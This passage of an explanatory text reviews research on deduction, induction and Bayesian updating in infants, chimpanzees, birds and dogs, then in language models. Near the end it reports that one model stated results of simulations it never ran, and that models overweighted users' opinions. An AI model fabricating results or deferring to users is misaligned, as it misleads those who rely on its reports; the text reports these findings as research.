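The infants might have looked longer at the unexpected ending because it showed an umbrella twice in a row. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues therefore made films in which the expected ending showed the same object twice and the unexpected ending showed two different objects. Both age groups still looked longer at the unexpected ending. In these films, the infants' pupils also widened more when they could work out what was in the cup than in similar films where they already knew. They looked from the visible object to the cup in 71 per cent of trials when they could work it out, compared with 50 per cent when they already knew.

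These results are good evidence that infants use what they see in one place to form an expectation about another. They are weaker evidence that infants reason with "or" and "not". Engelmann and colleagues mention that infants may only keep track of objects. An infant who has just seen the only umbrella outside the cup could be surprised to see one inside it without having considered any alternatives.

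Infants might instead guess what is in the cup and change the guess if it turns out to be wrong. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* argues that this would not work well enough. The first guess is right half the time, and a second random guess is right in half of the remaining cases, so infants would be right only 75 per cent of the time. However, this calculation assumes that an infant might repeat a guess that has failed. An infant who remembered that the umbrella was elsewhere would be right every time.

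Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also consider a Bayesian explanation, in which infants rank the possibilities and go through them one at a time. They prefer the logical explanation because it requires fewer assumptions. But a Bayesian infant could instead keep both possibilities in mind and set the probability of one to zero, as in the lawn example. This requires little more than the deduction does.

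Toddlers' eye movements provide a more direct test of whether they reject one option before choosing the other. In *A Continuity in Logical Development* (2024), Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda gave 36 toddlers aged about 2 to 3 one of three tasks. In the first, a toddler might see a ball and an unfamiliar object and hear "Point at the dax". Toddlers could succeed just by matching the new word to the new object. But if they work by elimination, those already looking at the unfamiliar object should glance at the ball before pointing, to check that it is not the dax.

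The other tasks used the same design with animals' likes and with a race in which "the winner is not the lion". Across all three tasks, toddlers who were already looking at the right answer glanced at the other option and back in 57 per cent of trials that called for elimination, compared with 23 per cent of other trials. After such a glance, they pointed within about 1.4 seconds of looking back, faster than when they already knew the word or fact, which suggests they were sure of their answer. The glances support the view that toddlers reasoned by elimination rather than by matching new words to new things. But toddlers might also have glanced at the other option to compare the two, without reasoning that one of them had to be right.

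### What chimpanzees do with three and four cups

Engelmann and colleagues tested 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The study was a registered report, so the researchers committed to their methods and analyses before collecting data. The chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of two-cup trials. The 14 that individually did better than chance went on to the three-cup task, where they chose the certain cup only 51 per cent of the time.

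Thirteen of the chimpanzees completed the four-cup task. When the experimenter showed that one cup was empty, they chose the other cup in its pair in 48 per cent of trials. In a control condition, the four cups stood in one group and the food could be in any two of them, so the empty cup had no partner. The chimpanzees then chose the cup in the corresponding position in 29 per cent of trials. They were evidently using the pairs, which they would not have done if they were only avoiding the empty cup or thinking "maybe A, maybe B". When the experimenter removed food from a cup, they chose a cup from the other pair in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent in the control condition.

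Brian Leahy and Susan Carey propose an explanation that fits these results: young children and animals make one guess about where each piece of food is and treat it as a fact, rather than as one of several possibilities. A chimpanzee that sees an empty cup would assume that one piece of food is in the other cup of that pair, and guess at random which cup of the second pair holds the other piece. It would then choose at random between the two cups it believes contain food.

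Engelmann and colleagues also consider Bayesian updating, but object that it does not predict success rates of about 50 per cent. It does if chimpanzees choose each cup in proportion to its probability of containing a reward, much as people tend to give answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. After the experimenter reveals an empty cup, the remaining cups have probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so chimpanzees would choose the certain cup 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or half, of the time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each strategy would lead to the best choice.

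| Strategy | Three cups | Four cups, empty cup shown | Four cups, food removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Updating, then choosing the most probable cup | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Updating, then choosing in proportion to probability | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One guess for each piece of food, treated as fact | 50 | 50 | Nearly 100 |
| "Maybe A, maybe B" | 33 to 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Avoiding the empty cup | 33 | 33 | 67 |
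| What the chimpanzees did | 51 | 48 | 85 |

(The range for "maybe A, maybe B" depends on whether the animal prefers a certain reward to a possible one.)

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that their results fit non-deductive accounts best. Inattention could also have lowered the scores, but a simpler procedure with eight chimpanzees, four of them new to the task, gave almost the same rates. An earlier experiment counts against the guessing theory, because chimpanzees preferred a single cup that certainly contained food to a set of six cups with food in one. If they treated each guess as a fact, they should have found the two equally attractive. Choosing individual cups in proportion to their probability of containing food would not produce this preference either, because the six probabilities of 1/6 add up to 1, the same as the single cup's probability.

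### Easier tasks and stricter controls

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) tested the guessing theory with only two cups. A chimpanzee chose a cup that might contain a grape, then could keep that cup or take a visible half grape instead. Nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11 per cent of trials when they had watched the experimenter hide the whole one, and in about 53 per cent when they had not. If they treated their guesses as facts, the two rates should have been equal. When they had not seen the hiding, the chosen cup held half a grape on average, so it was reasonable to take each option about equally often.

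In later experiments, the experimenter opened and removed the other cup before offering the half grape. If that cup held the whole grape, the chosen cup must be empty and the half grape is the better option. In the first version, the chimpanzees' choices over both sessions did not differ reliably according to whether the removed cup held the grape. In an improved version, nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 71 per cent of trials after seeing the whole grape removed, and in about 13 per cent after seeing an empty cup removed. Six of the nine showed a reliable difference.

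So chimpanzees understand, without language, that what is in one cup depends on what is in the other. But Jones and Call acknowledge that the task cannot distinguish deduction from adjusting a probability. Also, a chimpanzee certain that its cup was empty should have taken the half grape every time, unless it was distracted or found it hard to give up its first choice.

Some baboons and a parrot have also done well with four cups. In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues let olive baboons open one cup themselves and then choose again. Four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests, and three of these chose the partner of an empty cup more often than chance. But when the first cup held food, the same three chose from the other pair no more often than chance. In 2019 the psychologist Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, including Mody and Carey, reported that a grey parrot named Griffin did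 better than 5-year-old children with both three and four cups. Control trials ruled out a habit of choosing the cup next to the empty one. Griffin's success shows that these tasks do not require a human mind, although he had far more training than most animals.

In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025), Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species with both procedures. When the experimenter opened the first cup, the apes switched to the other pair in 60 per cent of trials if that cup was empty and 69 per cent if it contained food, a small difference (chance was 67 per cent). The best result came from an orangutan who opened the first cup herself. She switched pairs in 8 per cent of trials after finding nothing and 90 per cent after finding food.

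An ape could produce this pattern by following a simple rule, "switch after a success, stay after a failure". Jones and Call therefore retested nine of the more successful apes, tested six new chimpanzees, and added trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair. In those trials, an ape that finds food should stay and an ape that finds nothing should switch.

The apes responded differently when both pieces were in one pair, so they were not just following the rule. But when the two kinds of trial were mixed, their switching rates in the original kind no longer differed reliably. Jones and Call conclude that apes could not apply the inference flexibly, though they also suspect the task demands too much memory and attention. The same groups had passed the two-cup task with the half grape, so this failure is better evidence that apes have trouble keeping track of several pairs than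 that they cannot eliminate one option.

### Broken breadsticks and unfamiliar pictures

An experiment with no empty container avoids some of these problems. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026) offered 12 apes a choice between a whole breadstick and a broken one. Covers hid all but the ends. The experimenter then slid one end of each breadstick. The other end of the whole breadstick moved too, while the other end of the broken one stayed still.

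Only one of the 12 apes passed at first, by choosing the whole breadstick in 10 of 12 trials. If all the apes had guessed, the chance of at least one doing that well would still have been about 21 per cent. More apes succeeded after the experimenter showed them how the breadsticks moved without covers.

In the last experiment, the experimenter hid a loose piece of breadstick with the whole one, so apes that had learned to avoid any cover with a loose piece under it would choose wrongly. Four of seven apes chose the whole breadstick in at least 81 per cent of trials, and all four chose correctly on their first trial. Schubiger and colleagues think inference is the best explanation. However, the experimenter also pushed one end of the broken breadstick under its cover, and the apes had already had 24 trials in which avoiding a breadstick that moved this way earned them food. The apes may have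 relied on that experience and ignored the loose piece. Even if they inferred that the breadstick was broken, they were inferring a cause from its effects, which is closer to abduction than to the disjunctive syllogism.

The evidence on dogs is also open to simpler explanations. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, takes the title from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for animals that test actions in their minds before trying them. Huber reviews a touchscreen task in which animals first learn that one picture is right and another is wrong. They then see four new pairs:

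1. The wrong picture appears with new picture 1, so they should choose 1.
2. The right picture appears with new picture 2, so they should reject 2.
3. Picture 1 appears with new picture 3, so they should choose 1 again.
4. Picture 2 appears with new picture 4, so they should choose 4.

Most of the parrots tested (keas and Goffin's cockatoos) had sessions in which they got all four choices right, which would happen by chance in one session in 16. Three of six dogs solved a similar task. But an animal that avoids the familiar wrong picture, chooses the familiar right one, and then repeats its earlier choices and rejections will also get all four right. Huber also describes a border collie that knew the names of more than 200 objects and, on hearing a new name, fetched the only unfamiliar object. As with the toddlers and the dax, the dog may have matched a new word to a new thing.

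### Transitive inference

If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cath, Ann must be taller than Cath. This is a transitive inference. The psychologist Jean Piaget did not find it in children under about seven, but researchers have since reported something similar in many animals.

Huber describes an experiment in which researchers trained squirrel monkeys on pairs of stimuli. Choosing A over B earned a reward, as did choosing B over C, C over D, and D over E. The monkeys then saw B and D together for the first time. Each had been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, but the monkeys almost always chose B. The researchers concluded that the monkeys had mentally arranged the stimuli in a line. Experiments with chimpanzees, rats, pigeons and even chicks have since given similar results.

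A rival explanation is that the animals learn a value for each stimulus and choose the one with the higher value. A is always the correct choice and E never is, and their values may affect those of the stimuli they appear with. In an invented example, A has a value of 1, B, C and D have 0.5 each, and E has 0. Each stimulus then gains a tenth of the average value of its partners. B, which appeared with A and C, rises to 0.575, while D, which appeared with C and E, rises only to 0.525. An animal that compared these values would choose B over D without having arranged the stimuli in order.

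Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving animals many extra trials with only D and E. The animals then get food for choosing D much more often, but D's place in the order doesn't change. An animal relying on values should start to prefer D to B, while one relying on the order should still choose B. According to Huber, pinyon jays worked out where unfamiliar birds stood in the dominance order after watching them interact. Watching other birds earns a jay no food, so values learned from rewards cannot easily explain this.

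Even an animal that puts the stimuli in order has not made a strict deduction. "Taller than" cannot go round in a circle, so the conclusion about Ann and Cath is guaranteed. But an experimenter could reward A over B, B over C, C over D and also D over B, as in rock, paper, scissors. To choose B over D, the animal has to assume that the rewards follow a single order, which its training does not guarantee.

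## Pattern recognition and use of evidence in animals

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons a long series of photographs. Pecking earned food only if the photograph included a person. The people varied in number, clothing and distance from the camera, and trees or cars partly hid some of them, so the pigeons couldn't rely on any single shape or colour. They still learned to peck mostly at photographs with people. They did the same with photographs they had never seen, where a bird that had only memorised the training pictures would have had to guess. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes this transfer to new examples as the hallmark of learning a category.

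Learning a category from examples and applying it to new cases is a simple form of induction. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues tested whether pigeons could do this with microscope images of benign and malignant breast tissue. In about two weeks, the pigeons' accuracy rose from chance to about 85 per cent, and they also did well on new images. With X-rays of suspicious lumps, however, they only memorised the training images and could not classify new ones.

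Pigeons can memorise enough to learn groups of photographs that experimenters have sorted at random, though they learn these far more slowly than real categories. They may also rely on small details. Delius and Delius (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons’ Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, taught six pigeons to distinguish two patterns of lights, one like a Z and the other like a Viking cross, and then showed them 84 pairs of altered patterns. The birds tended to choose the pattern that shared more lights with the rewarded original and fewer with the other. A score based on these shared lights had a correlation of 0.74 with their choices. Averaged across the birds, certain clusters of lights seemed to matter most, but the individual birds' results did not show these clusters.

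### Rules and overall similarity

A person sorting photographs might instead look for a rule. In *Categorization*, Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016) describe rule learning as a deliberate process in which a learner attends to one or a few features and tests guesses about them. In people, this process depends on working memory, and they can put the rule they learn into words.

Researchers can test whether animals learn rules by comparing two tasks that differ only in whether a simple rule works. The stimuli are discs with stripes that vary in width and tilt. In the first task, the category depends on one feature, such as the width of the stripes. In the second, it depends on a combination of width and tilt that is hard to put into words. On a graph of width against tilt, the second task is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so the categories are equally far apart in both. People and macaques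 learn the one-feature task faster. In 2011, J. David Smith and others gave both tasks to pigeons, which learned them equally fast.

Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, therefore suggest that rule-based category learning may be a specialisation of primates. Pigeons can still learn something abstract. Pusch and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. Those trained on 152 pairs a day could do so with new pictures, but those trained on far fewer pictures could not.

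Primates don't always look for rules. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which macaques sorted shapes into two families, each with a few exceptions that looked like members of the other family. After 15,000 attempts at four exceptions, one macaque still put them in the wrong family. People and pigeons made the same mistake early in a similar task with coloured patterns. All three species seem to start by assuming that things that look alike belong together. This assumption works much like a Bayesian prior, but it could equally result from how their visual systems represent pictures.

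### Learning from errors

The main explanation of how pigeons do this is associative learning, in which links between cues and outcomes grow stronger or weaker according to how wrong the animal's prediction was. In 1972 Robert Rescorla (not the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who defends realism about priors) and Allan Wagner published the standard equation:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is its change after a trial. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which is the animal's prediction. λ is the outcome, here 1 for food and 0 for no food. The learning rate, α, determines how much of the error the animal corrects. The table shows four trials with a tone and a learning rate of 0.3.

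| Trial | Outcome | Prediction | Error | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 0 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Food | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Food | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | No food | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.20 | 0.46 |

Because the error depends on all the cues together, an animal learns little about a cue that adds no new information. If the tone already has a strength of 1 when the experimenter adds a light, the error is zero and the light gains no strength. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise showed little fear of a light that later accompanied the noise.

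The same equation can produce categories. Suppose every photograph of a person shares one visual feature but has its own background. After one rewarded photograph, the shared feature and the first background each have a strength of 0.3. The prediction for the second photograph is then 0.3, so the error is 0.7, and the shared feature rises to 0.51 and the second background to 0.21. The two familiar photographs now have total strengths of 0.81 and 0.72, and a new photograph of a person has 0.51. Pigeons similarly classify new pictures well, but slightly less accurately than familiar ones.

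Soto and Wasserman's model works in this way, with features taken from a computer model of vision. It reproduces several other findings:

- Pigeons that train on more pictures learn more slowly but do better on new ones.
- They learn quickly when pictures with people earn food, and slowly when only pictures without people do.
- In one experiment, photographs from each of two categories were divided at random between two keys, making four keys in all. Guessing gives 25 per cent correct, recognising the category gives 50 per cent, and only a bird that knows each photograph can do better. Pigeons learned the categories first and the individual photographs later.

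In 2023 Brandon Turner and Edward Wasserman tested whether a still simpler model could explain how pigeons learn categories. The pigeons sorted patterns, such as rings and lines of different widths and angles, into two categories. Their accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to 95 per cent on the easier tasks, and to 68 per cent on a harder one. A model that only linked patterns to responses and corrected its errors learned in a similar way. So pigeons don't need rules to learn these categories, even those that a person would solve with a rule. This doesn't prove that pigeons have no other method, but the model explains most of their learning without one.

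Associative learning may also explain behaviour that looks like thinking ahead. In one experiment, apes chose a tool an hour or more before they could use it to get food. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this study and a similar one with ravens. In the simulations, a cue that leads to food acquires value of its own, so an animal that has learned to use a tool will pick it up even before the food is available. The simulated animals reproduced the main patterns in both studies without imagining the future. Lind concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, warns against both overlooking such explanations and assuming they are always correct.

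### The equation as a Bayesian estimator

Associative learning and Bayesian updating can be the same calculation. A learner who uses Laplace's rule puts the probability of success at 1/2 before any trials, and at 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 after one, two and three successes. The Rescorla–Wagner equation gives the same numbers if the associative strength starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 1/3 on the first trial, 1/4 on the second and 1/5 on the third. The rate falls because each new case matters less to a learner who has already seen many.

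With a fixed learning rate, the equation gives recent trials more weight than old ones. This is sensible if the chance of food changes over time, and for certain kinds of gradual change, Bayesian updating eventually uses a fixed rate too. The running average that fitted the behaviour of most mice in the decision task has the same form. So an animal that follows the equation may be approximating a Bayesian estimate without representing priors or likelihoods.

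The accounts can still differ when there are several cues. Suppose that food follows a tone and a light together, and later follows the tone alone. A Bayesian who initially thinks each cue is as likely as not to produce food, and that nothing else produces it, has three equally likely possibilities after the first stage: the tone works, the light works, or both do. The probability that the light works is therefore 2/3. The second stage rules out the possibility that only the light works, so the probability falls to 1/2. Under the Rescorla–Wagner equation, the light's strength does not change in the second stage, because the light is absent.

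People do rate the absent cue lower in experiments like this, which counts against the original equation. But in 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Wasserman changed the equation so that an expected cue loses strength when it is missing and the outcome occurs anyway. The revised equation predicts the same fall as the Bayesian account. Such experiments can rule out a particular associative or Bayesian model, but behaviour alone may never show which kind of process an animal uses, because researchers can adjust either kind of model to fit the results.

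### Samples from hidden populations

Pigeons need hundreds of trials to learn a category. Some animals, and human infants, can also use proportions when they have had little chance to learn from rewards.

In 2008 Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia showed 8-month-old infants an experimenter who drew five balls from a covered box with closed eyes. If four of the five were red, infants looked longer when the box turned out to contain mostly white balls than when it contained mostly red ones. The difference disappeared when the experimenter took the balls from a pocket instead of the box, so the infants were evidently not just reacting to mismatched colours. Their surprise makes sense, because the probability of drawing four red balls and one white from a large box is about 0.41 if 80 per cent of the balls are red, but about 0.006 if only 20 per cent are.

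Stephanie Denison and Xu then tested the idea by giving one-year-olds a choice. The children saw two jars with different proportions of lollipops in their favourite colour, and an experimenter took one lollipop from each jar, keeping it hidden. Most of the children chose the lollipop from the jar with the higher proportion of that colour.

Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues adapted this for bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in 2014. The apes, which preferred banana to carrot, saw two transparent buckets of banana pellets and carrot pieces. An experimenter took one item from each bucket, hiding one in each hand, and the ape picked a hand. The apes tended to pick the hand that had drawn from the bucket with the higher proportion of banana. They did so even when the other bucket held more banana pellets in total, so they were not just choosing the bucket with more banana.

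In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot, with black tokens that earned food and orange ones that did not. They used three kinds of control:

- Some pairs of jars had equal numbers of black tokens, and others had equal numbers of orange ones. A bird that only looked for many black tokens, or avoided many orange ones, would fail on one of these.
- A barrier across the jar kept the experimenter from reaching the lower tokens. The kea took account of the proportions above the barrier.
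- One experimenter had shown a preference for black tokens when drawing from a jar. When the jars had equal proportions, the kea favoured that experimenter's hand.

The simplest rival explanation is that the animals are attracted to a container full of good things, and therefore to whatever comes out of it. This could explain most of the ape results. It explains the barrier results less well, because the tokens below the barrier were still visible, although the birds might have learned to ignore places that a hand couldn't reach.

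In the choice tasks, an animal sees the population and only has to anticipate a sample, so it has no prior to revise. The infants in Xu and Garcia's study had to judge a hidden population from a sample, which is closer to Bayesian updating, but they only had to find one box more surprising than the other. These experiments are good evidence that infants, apes and kea are sensitive to proportions, but they don't test whether any of them combine a prior with a likelihood.

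### Chimpanzees and conflicting evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, come closer to doing so by giving chimpanzees two conflicting clues. The animals live at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 of them took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

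| Experiment | What the chimpanzees saw or heard | What they tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rattle from one box; food behind glass in the other | Switch if the rattle came first, stay if the view came first |
| 2 | Traces of food by one box; a rattle from the other | Switch if the traces came first, stay if the rattle came first |
| 3 | A view of food in one box, a rattle from another and no clue about a third; the first box is then removed | Choose the box that rattled |
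| 4 | The same rattle repeated, or the sound of another piece dropping in | Favour the box with the new sound |
| 5 | Something that discredits the first clue, or something harmless | Switch more often if the clue was discredited |

In the first two experiments, chimpanzees chose a box after the first clue and could choose again after the second. Sound was the weaker clue in experiment 1 and the stronger one in experiment 2, so a general preference for noisy boxes cannot explain both results. In some other trials, the chimpanzees got only one clue and received the contents of their first choice. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) explains that this kept them from knowing in advance which choice would count. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that 15 chimpanzees took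 part in these two experiments and that the effect of order was very unlikely to be due to chance in either (p < 0.001).

Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which Projeto GAP describes as Bayesian. As an invented example, suppose that two boxes are equally likely to hold the food, that a rattle from a box favours it by 2 to 1, and that seeing food in a box favours it by 10 to 1. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle from box A has odds of 2 to 1 for A. If it then sees food in box B, the odds become 5 to 1 for B, and it should switch. If it sees the food in B first, the odds are 10 to 1 for B. Hearing the rattle from A then lowers them to 5 to 1 for B, so it should stay with B.

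Three simpler strategies each fail to explain at least one of these results. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch whichever order the clues came in, and one that stuck to its first choice would never switch. An animal that made one guess about where the food was and treated it as a fact, as Leahy and Carey suggested for the cup tasks, would have no reason to prefer the rattling box once the best box was removed in experiment 3. The chimpanzees did prefer it, so they must have kept some record of the weaker clue.

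The remaining alternative explanation is that the animal has learned a value for each kind of clue and picks the available box with the highest value. It needs only to rank seeing food above hearing a rattle, and a rattle above crumbs. *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) quotes Engelmann, the senior researcher, as saying that "many other animals would pass this test", referring to the first two experiments. To distinguish ranking from Bayesian updating, researchers could set one strong clue for one box against several independent weak clues for another. Under the invented odds, four separate rattles would favour a box by 16 to 1, so an animal using Bayesian updating should choose it over a box where it had seen food once. An animal that compared only the best clue for each box would still choose the one where it had seen food.

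Experiment 4 provides some evidence of this, because chimpanzees treated a second piece of evidence differently from a repetition of the first. An animal that added the same value each time it heard a noise would have responded equally to both. However, the sound of another piece dropping in may also suggest that the box contains more food, which would make it attractive for a different reason.

The fifth experiment is the hardest to explain by ranking. The conference abstract describes a version that tested 22 chimpanzees with both visual clues and sounds. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. When the clue was a view of an apple through blurry glass, the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more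 often after seeing the stone or the picture (p < 0.001), and the effect was similar for sight and sound.

Bayes' rule explains why the stone matters. Suppose a box has a 0.5 chance of containing food and, independently, a 0.1 chance of containing a stone, and that it rattles if it contains either. The probability of a rattle is 0.55, so a rattle raises the probability of food to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Once the stone appears, the rattle is no longer informative, because the stone would have caused it anyway. The probability of food falls back to 0.5, and any clue favouring the other box can then determine the choice. Finding a leaf instead leaves the probability of food at 0.91. Similarly, learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain given wet grass.

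Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "within a reflective process", meaning that they consider why they believe something. Engelmann says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain otherwise. But a chimpanzee could behave this way by thinking only about what is in the boxes. If it decides that the stone made the rattle, or that the apple it saw was a picture, it can stop expecting food there and look elsewhere. It must still connect a noise with its cause, which is an impressive piece of abduction, but it doesn't need a belief about its own beliefs.

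Published reactions have mostly been favourable. In *Chimpanzees are natural scientists*, a commentary accompanying the study, Hare (2025) says that humans and chimpanzees share the potential to revise beliefs rationally. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not involved, was more cautious. Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* quotes him as saying the work "goes a long way towards suggesting" a capacity for reflection, and he told Scientific American he was agnostic about what the animals' reflections contain.

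Two other studies bear on how general the ability is. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes given conflicting evidence of equal strength looked for more, and first checked the place they had originally believed in, which fits the idea that they compare old and new evidence. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, 2-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched one person who always indicated the right place and another who did so half the time. When both people later used a new signal, none of the three groups trusted the unreliable person less. Learning over many trials that a source is unreliable may be harder than seeing a stone come out of a box.

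### Inference without stated rules

A pigeon that recognises tumours generalises from cases without any premises it could state. People who learn to recognise faces or handwriting may do the same. If so, their success is not evidence that they went through an argument or weighed a list of hypotheses. The pigeon's learning also counts against Popper's claim that there is no psychological induction, since in the associative model repeated experience directly strengthens an expectation. Popper could correctly reply that the model starts with features that make some pictures similar and others different, and that repetition cannot supply these. But a learner can have such built-in preferences and still learn by induction.

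Associative learning of this sort explains much less of how people generalize from a few examples. In Tenenbaum's number game, people who had seen four numbers accepted other powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. A learner that linked features to rewards could do this only if "power of two" was already one of its features, and even then four trials at a learning rate of 0.3 would leave it far from certain. The one-feature task with striped discs also suggests that people and macaques have a faster method for some categories. They may have a separate system for rules, as Smith and colleagues believe, or they may be better at attending to one feature at a time.

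How someone's accuracy improves can help show which method they are using. A person who improves slowly over hundreds of trials, and can't say what distinguishes the categories, is probably learning much as a pigeon does. If accuracy jumps from chance to nearly perfect within a few trials, the person has more likely found a rule. Researchers can then change the pictures so that the rule and overall similarity give different answers, and see which the person follows.

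## Tests of how language models draw inferences

Developers train a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions, and often to write out its reasoning before it answers. Nobody builds in rules of logic, a procedure for inventing hypotheses, or Bayes' rule, so a model that reasons in any of these ways learned to do so in training. This makes it a useful comparison with people, although it may have learned these methods from the many proofs, diagnoses and statistics textbooks by people in its training text.

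### Learning from examples as Bayesian updating

If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", the early model GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. Nobody trained it specifically to match names with nationalities, and its internal connections do not change as it processes the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

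Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is in effect updating on the examples. They assume that each training document follows a hidden concept, such as a short biography that gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to work out which concept the document follows. A prompt full of examples calls for the same inference:

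P(next word | prompt) = the sum, over all concepts, of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two concepts are possible, "nationality" with a prior of 0.2 and "occupation" with a prior of 0.8. An example like "Albert Einstein was German" has a probability of 0.6 under "nationality" and 0.1 under "occupation". One such example raises the probability of "nationality" to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.9.

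Real prompts that list examples differ from ordinary text. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept the examples share than the unusual format obscures. The proof assumes a simplified kind of text and a model that has learned its statistics perfectly. Such a model must give the probabilities that Bayes' rule implies, whatever steps it takes, so the theory shows that its predictions match Bayesian updating but not how it computes them.

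In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether real language models make predictions as a Bayesian would. If a coin's tosses are independent once one knows its bias, a Bayesian makes the same prediction after heads, heads, tails as after tails, heads, heads. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that language models violated it, and also cites a finding that models give evidence more or less weight depending on its position in the prompt. These results count against the idea that models treat examples as independent draws. They don't exclude every Bayesian account, since order matters in most text and the predictions of a Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also depend on order.

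### Updating with and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues asked models to state their credences. They first checked whether the credences were open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Credences are open to one if they break the rules of probability, for example by making a film more likely to score at least 95 per cent on a review site than at least 90 per cent. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers broke these rules. When they asked them in one conversation, answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 cases, and answers from Google's smaller Gemma 4 did so in one.

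One of the two tasks in the main experiments was Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The correct likelihoods are unknown, so the researchers used the model's own. If the model gives "yes" to "Does it swim?" a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.3 for a cat, then a "yes" should triple the odds of otter against cat. This tests whether the model's updates are consistent with its own likelihoods. The model also adds new animals to its list of candidates during the game, and Bayes' rule does not specify how to do that.

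In the other task, ProteinWorld, the model has to assign an invented protein to one of eight classes by choosing among six experiments. The prompt states the prior and how the experiments work, so there is a correct posterior to compare with the model's answer. Each world has new names and numbers, so models can't rely on remembered facts.

Without written reasoning, all five models tested on these tasks soon drifted from the Bayesian answer. Their credence in the right animal or protein ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering. When they did, their posteriors in the simpler version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and the larger Gemma 4 model did as well as the ideal Bayesian. That model also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten rounds of Twenty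 Questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no formula for the likelihoods, so the only practical method was to simulate many cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. (Wong and colleagues' tug-of-war system also had a language model write programs, but the researchers had fixed that procedure in advance.)

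The invented simulations show that a model's written reasoning is not always a record of how it got its answer. But it is hard to see how a model could reach nearly exact posteriors over eight unfamiliar classes without calculating them, so this is good evidence that reasoning models can carry out the steps of Bayes' rule, much as a statistician does on paper. Xie and colleagues' theory concerns what happens without any written steps, so this result doesn't support it. The failures without reasoning don't refute the theory either, because a network could predict words in a Bayesian way and still be unable to state a posterior. Similarly, people may combine sight and touch well and still fail the taxi problem.

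Models are also less consistent when someone expresses an opinion. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for priors, likelihoods and posteriors on questions such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. They then added a prediction attributed to either the user or an unnamed third party. An opinion can be evidence, so some change is reasonable, but the models gave extra weight to the user's. This usually moved models that already overreacted to evidence further from Bayes' rule, though it could accidentally move models that underreacted closer to it.

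### Training a model on a Bayesian's guesses

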